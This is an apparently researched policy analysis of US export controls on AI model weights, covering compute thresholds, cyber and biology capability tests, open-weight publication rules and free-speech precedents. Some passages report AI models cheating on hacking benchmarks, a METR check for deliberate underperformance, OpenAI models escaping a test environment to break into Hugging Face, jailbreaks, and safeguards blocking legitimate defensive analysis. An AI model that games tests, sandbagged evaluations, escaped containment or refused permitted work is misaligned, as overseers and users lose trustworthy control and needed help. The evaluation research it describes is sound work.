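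No public count of models above 10²⁶ can be complete. Epoch has no compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Its older count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ dates from when Google's Veo 2 was a recent video model, so it is of little use for estimating the number in late 2026.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 with more than 10²⁵ (90 percent confidence intervals). The paper estimates how much computing power will be available for AI and divides the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI concluded from a separate forecast that regulators must either raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. BIS would have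 had that problem with 4E091, since each closed model above the threshold could have led to license applications for many customers.

Kumar and Manning also tried thresholds that move with the largest model. The number of models above them stays roughly the same from year to year, though again with wide confidence intervals. The middle column below shows their distances applied to GPT-6 Astra.

| Distance below the largest model | Threshold if the largest took 9.4×10²⁶ | Median number of models covered each year |
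|---|---|---|
| About 3-fold | 3.0×10²⁶ | 7 |
| 10-fold | 9.4×10²⁵ | 15 |
| About 32-fold | 3.0×10²⁵ | 21 to 22 |

BIS's fixed threshold is currently close to the 10-fold line, but it will not stay close. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the 10-fold line would reach 1.7×10²⁷ by September 2028.

A moving threshold would keep BIS's workload manageable, but one company's new model could change the classification of another company's old one. BIS would also need to know how much computation the largest model took, which its developer might not disclose. And a model trained with 10²⁶ operations that can help someone build a weapon would be no less dangerous after a rival trained a larger one.

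### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity, a form of the loss where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

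The fall in loss could have come from more computation, better methods or both, and the loss figures alone cannot separate them. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research along with larger training runs. If so, part of the acceleration came simply from more compute. If better methods account for most of the fall, 10²⁶ is becoming less useful as a dividing line faster than before. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

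The earlier, flatter part of the curve is just as much of a problem for a compute threshold. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. However, Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

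Two broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A better-pretrained model may therefore not score proportionally higher on tests that allow long outputs.

BIS could in principle use pretraining loss instead of compute, since loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs. But like compute, loss misses improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. Loss is also harder to compare between companies,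 because it varies with the test text and with how a model divides text into tokens. A developer might even be able to raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

### A first filter or a measure of risk

Much of the debate about compute thresholds took shape in 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Heim and Koessler defended compute as the best tool then available for finding potentially risky models and triggering further scrutiny, but they did not claim it was sufficient. They considered it "misguided" to argue over whether capability thresholds were better, because regulators could use them to supplement compute thresholds.

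Sara Hooker argued the same year that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker also called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in passages that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes. Results since then mostly support the point about change, because reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use have both become much more important. Of these, only reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute.

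*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts many of Hooker's criticisms but replies that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well. It distinguishes rules about process from rules that restrict what a company may do. If the law only requires developers to register large models, a poor threshold makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms. If the law stops developers from deploying a model, the government needs to weigh costs and benefits carefully and use criteria it can adapt. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* also bases its case on compute being an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though it concedes that the method is imperfect.

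These defenses fit a duty to notify BIS better than they fit 4E091. Under that entry's license requirement, an error in the threshold could have made a developer lose a sale, or let a dangerous model through without review. Errors in a notification threshold of 10²⁶ would do less harm, and BIS could examine the reported models before deciding which exports to restrict. But developers would still not have to report a small model distilled from a much stronger one, and BIS could recognize such a model as dangerous only by testing what it can do.

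## Capability tests as the dividing line

A control based on capability would require a license for a model's weights if tests showed that the model could do some specified harmful thing well enough, however much computation its training took. This is closer to what the government worries about, but it is harder to write into a regulation because a model's score depends on how the tester runs the test, and tests now become too easy for the best models within months.

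### What the rule would have to specify

A capability entry would need to define an ability, name a test for it, set the score at which the control begins, and specify who runs the test. It would also need a date to fix which versions of the model and the test count. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the two obvious candidates, and testing for one differs a good deal from testing for the other.

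| Element | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Turning a software flaw into a working attack | Helping an untrained person produce a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Test | The model attacks real software on an isolated computer | The model designs sequences and writes laboratory protocols |
| Score | Successful attacks, which a program can count | Experts' opinion of whether the protocols would work |
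| Tester | Someone who can switch off the model's safeguards | The same, with permission to see controlled answers |
| Date | Versions of the model, the target software and the test | Versions of the model and the question set |

A cyber tester can let the model carry out the harmful act because the network is simulated, but a biology tester has to stop well short of a weapon and grade parts of the work. A model might write an excellent protocol for a step that isn't the difficult one. However, the CCL already lists the relevant pathogens and toxins, so a drafter would find the danger in biology easier to define than to test for.

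The government has already tried to set a cyber threshold, though for a different purpose. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, as published in the Federal Register, told several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking only cyber capabilities and to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to its first outside partners.

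The White House said in August that it had finalized the voluntary framework for this testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on September 10. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test. But exporters normally classify their own items, which they can't do if the threshold score is secret. A secret threshold could work as a CCL entry only if the government tested every model that might be near it.

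### What the US and British institutes test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded the AI Safety Institute, whose technical opinions exporters could have used under 4E091. CAISI often works with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026, the two tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

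One of the two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward taking control. The top outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a complete run shows little more than that a model can attack a small, poorly defended company.

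UK AISI also runs narrower cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. CAISI tests general ability too, and its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 covered software, science and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). Outsiders may see less of CAISI's work in future. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

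None of these results has legal force in export control. Trump's June AI order says that nothing in its frontier-model section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) counts more than 40 CAISI evaluations and agreements with five developers, and argues that Congress would have to separately create the power to act on such findings. BIS could rely on a test result when it sends an is-informed letter. But four members of Congress had to ask Commerce which evaluations lay behind the June order on two Claude models (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

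A control list entry based on this work could cover the weights of any model that, with its safeguards off, completes The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. In July 2026, it would have covered the two best closed models but not Kimi K3. This hypothetical entry is about as concrete as a capability control can be, so it is useful for showing the problems with such controls.

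### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The first problem with a capability test is choosing which ability to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could use it to secure their software. It also announced a leap in the model's ability both to find software flaws and to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on these two abilities in June and reached a different conclusion about each.

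Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A threshold based on the ability to exploit flaws could have separated these models from their predecessors.

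The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The best models already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch looked at results in the field. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's program came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and the organizations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview mostly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

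Under an entry for "advanced cyber capabilities", the exporter of Mythos Preview would therefore have found that the model clearly qualified on one skill and only might have qualified on the other. Exploitation is easier to measure, so BIS could control it alone, though a real attacker needs both skills.

The jump itself is open to dispute. In June testimony, Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* described the latest models as "in line with long term trends". The Forum speaks for the leading developers. It was citing a forecast for a general programming benchmark, so its claim does not contradict Epoch's index, which covers only cyber tasks. But the testimony does suggest that whether a model looks exceptional depends on the trend line the tester compares it with.

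### The same weights with different scores

A model's score also depends on the tools, the instructions, the number of attempts and the amount of computation it gets. Some of the benchmarks in Epoch's index count only a single attempt. On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model gets credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

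1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

So with a threshold of 50 percent, the model is far below the line under one rule and far above it under the other.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate well. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent will complete at least five of ten attempts in 37 percent of such tests. Under the hypothetical entry, its developer could rerun the test until the model completed fewer than five. BIS could require a hundred attempts instead, but at 100 million tokens each, testing one model once would take up to ten billion tokens.

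A model's score also depends on how the target is set up. ExploitBench leaves standard security defenses on, while ExploitGym, another benchmark in the index, turns them off. The rule would have to specify each of these choices, and an attacker could ignore all of them. Someone who builds better tools for a model next year might raise its score without changing the weights.

Measuring how long a task a model can handle is one way to avoid relying on a single test. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. It is good for following trends but less reliable for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a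 systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at ten hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about 4.3 to 23 hours, and a license requirement depends on the individual figure.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A drafter who doubled the threshold every few years would therefore not raise the difficulty by equal steps.

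### Tests that models outgrow or see in advance

A test is no longer useful for comparing models once they solve nearly all of it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in one of UK AISI's test sets, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Without the limit, UK AISI could not have calculated a reliable time horizon for them. Similar saturation had already confused the debate about Mythos Preview. Some people thought GPT-5.5 was just as good, partly because both models were near the top of the benchmarks then in use. Others had seen scores from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, so a control list entry would have to specify the version.

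METR has run into the same limit outside cybersecurity. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities without first building more hard tasks. It has since added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented these results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

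The difficulty is partly that models' remaining weaknesses are in work a computer cannot grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check whether an exploit works, but checking a laboratory protocol takes an expert or an experiment. A government that relied on tests would therefore tend to control cyber capabilities more precisely than biological ones, regardless of which are more dangerous.

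The threshold would also become outdated quickly. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Capabilities that double every 4.7 months grow almost sixfold in a year. If BIS set a threshold at the level of the best model at the time, ordinary models might well pass it within a year.

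Test questions can leak, too. If a benchmark is public, a developer may unintentionally train on the answers, and the model's score then partly measures memorization. Some models also cheat during the test. In 2025 CAISI searched its own records and found models that had looked up published solutions to hacking challenges online. Others produced the result the automatic grader checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks, but a developer whose model narrowly exceeded the threshold would ask BIS to check the records for it.

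### What a low score proves

A test in which a model breaks into a network proves that it can, but a failure shows only that it didn't with the tools and budget it was given. Kimi K3 gained full control on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If the flaws were a random sample, that result would rule out a success rate above about 7 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for the same setup. The testers ran only a selected set of evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Someone who downloaded the weights could also fine-tune them for attacks.

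An export threshold based on test scores would discourage elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of a model. Developers usually want high scores, so they look for the prompts and tools that produce them. But a developer that wants to sell weights in Chile without a license would want a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to put little effort into elicitation.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a capability test. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged it unlikely that the model was strategically underperforming, though the review also found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, so its confidence depended partly on the developer's cooperation.

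BIS could allow for weak elicitation by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. If it feared models that complete The Last Ones half the time, it might require a license for any model that succeeds in at least two of ten attempts. This would catch more harmless models, but BIS could correct that error by granting a license, which is easier than correcting a failure to control a dangerous model whose weights have already been exported.

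### Safeguards and the weights underneath

Developers train models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. The filters are outside the weights, so a developer can change what users get from a model without changing the item that the CCL would classify. UK AISI and CAISI tested closed US models with these filters turned off to see the most the models could do, but the public versions have them on. Whatever safeguards Kimi K3 had did not stop it from attempting attacks.

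Testing without safeguards makes sense for an export of weights, because the recipient can leave out the filters and try to train away the refusals. A customer who only gets answers over the internet can do neither, so a fair test of that service would leave the safeguards on and measure how much a determined user could get past them. The same model could then be above the line as a file but below it as a service. A newly discovered "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards, could quickly push the service above the line without changing the result for the weights. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 reportedly began with a jailbreak, so it was about the service.

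A general model's abilities are also hard to separate. A developer can remove two controlled documents from a training set and export the rest, but it can't reliably remove exploit writing from a model's weights and sell a hospital only the ability to translate patient records. If an entry had one paragraph for cyber and another for biology, a model that met either would need a license for every customer. The CCL has long treated machine tools this way, whatever the buyer plans to make with them. But nearly every business might want a general model, whereas few want a precision machine tool. Licensing officers would have to distinguish between all these customers and uses, because the classification would cover them all.

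### "As capable" as the best published model

Note 2 to 4E091 depended on a model's general capability, although the entry did not test for dangerous abilities. The note exempted a closed model if it took less computation to train than a model matching the best published one would. The match was based on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" that BIS never specified.

Suppose P is the best published model, and Q is a closed model trained with the most efficient published methods and 1.3×10²⁶ operations. If Q does at least as well as P, then 1.3×10²⁶ operations are enough to match P, and Q needs a license. If Q does worse, matching P must take more operations, and Q is exempt. The scores below are invented.

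| Benchmark | P (published) | Q (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 70 |
| Programming | 70 | 75 |
| Exploit development | 30 | 60 |
| **Average of all four** | 67.5 | 71.25 |
| **Average without exploit development** | 80 | 75 |
| **Exploit development at 10 percent, the others at 30 percent each** | 75 | 73.5 |

With a simple average of all four benchmarks, Q is ahead and needs a license. If BIS leaves out exploit development, which is hardly a "widely used" benchmark, P is ahead and Q is exempt, even though Q is twice as good at the capability BIS would worry about. If BIS includes it and weights the other three equally, Q is ahead only when exploit development counts for more than one-seventh of the total.

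Rescaling the exploit scores can reverse that result. Epoch's reviewers treated 65 percent as the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because many of the flaws in it probably cannot give an attacker full control. If BIS divided the exploit scores here by 0.65, P's 30 would become 46.2 and Q's 60 would become 92.3. With exploit development weighted at 10 percent, P would then score 76.6 overall and Q 76.7, and Q would need a license again.

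Averaging benchmark scores also assumes that ten points mean as much on one benchmark as on another. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, an average of them has no clear meaning. Real comparisons face similar problems. UK AISI found one open-weight model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. When UK AISI and CAISI estimated overall cyber capability, they based Kimi K3's figure on ExploitBench alone and the other models' figures on a wider range of tasks.

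### Why tests are still better than compute

These problems are serious, but several arise only with relative standards and averages. BIS could avoid those by testing for one ability at a fixed level. The hypothetical entry for The Last Ones has no weightings of different tests to dispute, and publishing another model would not change who needs a license.

A test like that also detects improvements that a compute threshold misses, such as those from distillation, better data or reinforcement learning. The score also reflects the benefit of longer reasoning, up to the token limit. Conversely, 4E091 would have covered a closed video generator trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, even though such a model could not break into computer systems.

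Errors in capability tests are also easier to find than errors in a compute threshold. A tester can read the record of an attack and check that it worked, and a developer that disagrees can point to the step that failed. Training operations can be counted accurately even after the count has stopped predicting how dangerous a model is, and the count wouldn't reveal the problem.

Developers already use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that covers advanced cyber threats, and such frameworks require more safeguards once a model reaches a set capability. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating these thresholds can be challenging. When a test becomes too easy to distinguish between models, a company can revise its own framework,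 but BIS would have to amend a regulation.

Compute would still help BIS decide which models to test first, provided BIS can also test a small model when it has another reason for concern. For cyber capabilities, a fixed test with a generous margin and a regular replacement schedule looks workable now. For biology, the score is an expert's opinion of a protocol that nobody should carry out, so BIS would probably have to rely on case-by-case judgment for some time.

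## Published weights and free speech

BIS can use capability tests to identify which models to worry about, but a license requirement is useful only while the weights are private. Under § 734.7 of the EAR, published technology and software are usually not subject to the EAR. A US developer that sells weights privately to a bank in Chile is exporting an item that BIS could choose to control. If the developer posts the same file on a public website, the bank can download it and BIS normally has no say. According to the Harvard Law Review, the exclusion writes First Amendment values of free access to information into export law.

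### What counts as published

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Its examples include open libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and public websites. A paid subscription also qualifies if anyone who wants one can buy it.

Whether weights count as published depends largely on whether recipients may share them. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files, so those weights are clearly published. A developer that sends weights to 500 approved companies under confidentiality agreements has not published them.

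Some licenses fall in between. A license that lets anyone share the weights but forbids certain uses does not literally restrict dissemination, but one that allows sharing only with people who accept the same terms might. BIS does not appear to have ruled on either kind. The closest guidance is BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, under which encryption source code can count as publicly available even if companies must pay a royalty on products they develop with it.

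The exclusion can also apply shortly before publication. An author may send a manuscript, data set, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to journal reviewers or to researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. A university laboratory could probably share weights with a foreign reviewer on this basis, but a company that had not decided whether to release its model could not.

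Publishing a model does not publish later versions of it. If a company privately fine-tunes an open-weight model, the new weights are unpublished and can be subject to the EAR, even if nearly all the training went into the public version. Note 1 to 4E091 exempted many such models from that entry's license requirement, but § 734.7 has no similar exemption. BIS treats encryption products the same way. Its *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that a program is not publicly available merely because it incorporates open-source code.

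### The exceptions for encryption and gun files

BIS keeps control of two kinds of published file, and both show how it might do the same for weights.

The first is some encryption software. Published source code under 5D002 is generally not subject to the EAR, but if it uses "non-standard cryptography," roughly a proprietary or unpublished method, the developer must first email BIS and the government's encryption coordinator a copy or a link. The regulation requires this email only for non-standard methods, although BIS's web page reads as if every publisher of encryption source code had to send one. Compiled 5D002 code remains subject to the EAR unless the matching source code is public too. A free mass-market app can also fall outside the EAR once the company has classified it under 5D992.c.

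These rules affect the serving program in an open release but not the weights. BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* specifies that making controlled encryption software available online for transfer abroad can count as an export. This suggests that posting other files online is not in itself an export, since BIS would otherwise have had little need for a special provision.

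The second exception covers files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make certain firearms, or their frames or receivers. BIS added it in a rule published in January 2020 that moved many firearms from the State Department's regulations to the EAR. The exception does not cover an ordinary drawing of the same gun, which a person would have to interpret before making anything. Weights are more like the printer file, because people load them into a machine and seldom read them. BIS could therefore write a similar exception for weights, but as of August 2026, § 734.7 had only these two.

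### Models offered only through an app

Anyone with a phone can use a leading closed model, so its developer might seem to have published it. The Harvard Law Review calls § 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reasoning that the section excludes widely disseminated software.

This argument looks weak for the models themselves. The same essay points out that a user of Fable never sees the weights, architecture or source code. That helps Anthropic argue that it has not released the model to foreigners. But if no user has received the model, Anthropic has not made it available to the public either.

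The app is a separate item from the weights on the server. BIS gives free apps as a common example of publicly available software, so the program on the user's phone may be published while the weights are not. If the app includes a small model that runs on the phone, however, every user receives a copy of that model's weights. BIS's example suggests that these weights would be published, but that is hard to reconcile with the wording of § 734.7 if the app's terms forbid copying.

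### BIS's reasons for leaving open models alone

When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote 4E091 in January 2025, it cited its general practice of not requiring licenses for open weights. Its other reasons depended on the state of AI at the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones because closed developers used more computing power and had better unpublished methods.

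BIS also thought that publication did more good than harm "for now." Small research groups could study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and governments could examine the models' risks for themselves. Small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks.

An incident in July 2026 supports the point about defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a US AI company. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish the analysis from an attack, so they blocked it. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

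The freedom to run open models also helps attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models it was compared with. Better safeguards would not have solved the problem, because people who run an open model themselves can get around them.

It is unclear whether any open-weight model has passed 10²⁶ operations. The most obvious candidate is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, with its weights due by July 27. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but the 6*ND* formula counts only the parameters a model uses on each token. Kimi K3 would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 6 trillion tokens of training if it used all its parameters on each token,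 but it would need about 167 trillion tokens if it used 100 billion parameters.

Training methods have improved since January 2025, so even a reliable count would be weak evidence of whether BIS's judgment still holds, and the gap in capability is better evidence.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, and most estimates from 2026 put them four to eight months behind the best closed models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an April test of overall capability. In July, UK AISI published its first public comparison of cyber capabilities, in which GLM-5.2 was the best open model. Zvi Mowshowitz informally estimated the gap for Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3*.

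| Open model | Source of estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz | Overall capability | At least 4, probably 6 |

Public rankings made the gap look smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). But UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models at cyberattacks, and its developer, Moonshot, said it trailed the most powerful proprietary models. None of these estimates includes the closed models released since July, such as GPT-6 Astra.

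UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber capabilities has become shorter. A rough calculation suggests that the difference in capability has not shrunk. At UK AISI's doubling times of eight months for late 2025 and 4.7 months for early 2026, the old lag corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4, and the new one to a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8.

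### What foreign open models leave for a US control to do

A foreign buyer who cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one that is only months behind. Neither a BIS license requirement for every American model nor a US ban on publishing weights would remove that alternative.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that restrictions also push customers toward those alternatives. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order on the two Claude models and advertised access without borders. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The order came only in June, so most of that growth must have had other causes, such as price. Graylin and Rosenwasser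 also observe that China narrowed the gap during three years of chip controls, but this does not show how wide the gap would have been without the controls.

The US government has some influence over the supply of foreign models. In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List. Foreign parties on this BIS list can receive specified US items only under a license. Listing Moonshot could make its next model harder to train, but it would not recall weights already published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

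Uren reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models, and expects it to become less comfortable with releasing models whose safeguards are easy to remove. If China did restrict the supply of new open-weight models, an American control would accomplish more than it can now.

The main reply to the foreign availability argument is that delaying access is still worthwhile. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a new closed model six months before any open model matches it. The thief gets that capability six months early, and preventing this is roughly the most a control on weights can do. Six months could matter a great deal in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers, and need it first, because attackers who get the same model at the same time can do a lot of damage before defenders finish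 patching. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a warning from UK AISI that a shorter gap between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that an export control can gain time but adds that "friction is not safety." The time is useful only if defenders have the better model during it. Delay is therefore a much stronger argument for a control on weights, which still lets defenders use the model over the internet, than for an order that cuts off access.

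### The encryption and gun-file cases

If BIS tried to close the gap by requiring a license to publish weights, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government used export controls to restrict encryption code. Rozenshtein (2024) reviews them in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

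Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that the paper and the source code were protected speech. It suggested that object code was too.

The Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein but limited its reasoning to source code, which cryptographers use to explain ideas to one another. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, but the court answered that code with a practical use could still be protected. The court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they decided. *Bernstein* is therefore not precedent, although other courts have often cited it.

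In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against distributing a program for defeating DVD copy protection, even though it treated the program as speech. The court reasoned that the order targeted the program's function and restricted speech only incidentally.

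The dispute over 3D-printed guns raised the same problem with files that are further from ordinary language. A Fifth Circuit majority left restrictions on distributing the files in place, while a dissenting judge relied on *Corley* to argue that they deserved protection. Of these cases, this one is closest to model weights, because both kinds of file are mainly used to make a machine do something.

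### Weights as speech or as functional objects

Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly functional and that the encryption cases do not protect them. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein adds that weights do not count as speech just because people can learn something by examining a model, and borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Kerr pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this does not make the padlock speech.

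Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. Someone might also post weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply to the protest, but the government could still win if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

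The functional view seems right for a private sale to a bank, which is buying a working model rather than taking part in a scientific discussion. It is less convincing for published weights, because researchers study them to learn how models work, and BIS itself counted safety research among the benefits of open models. Weights are hard to read without a computer, but so is most scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that the primary use of weights is still to run the model.

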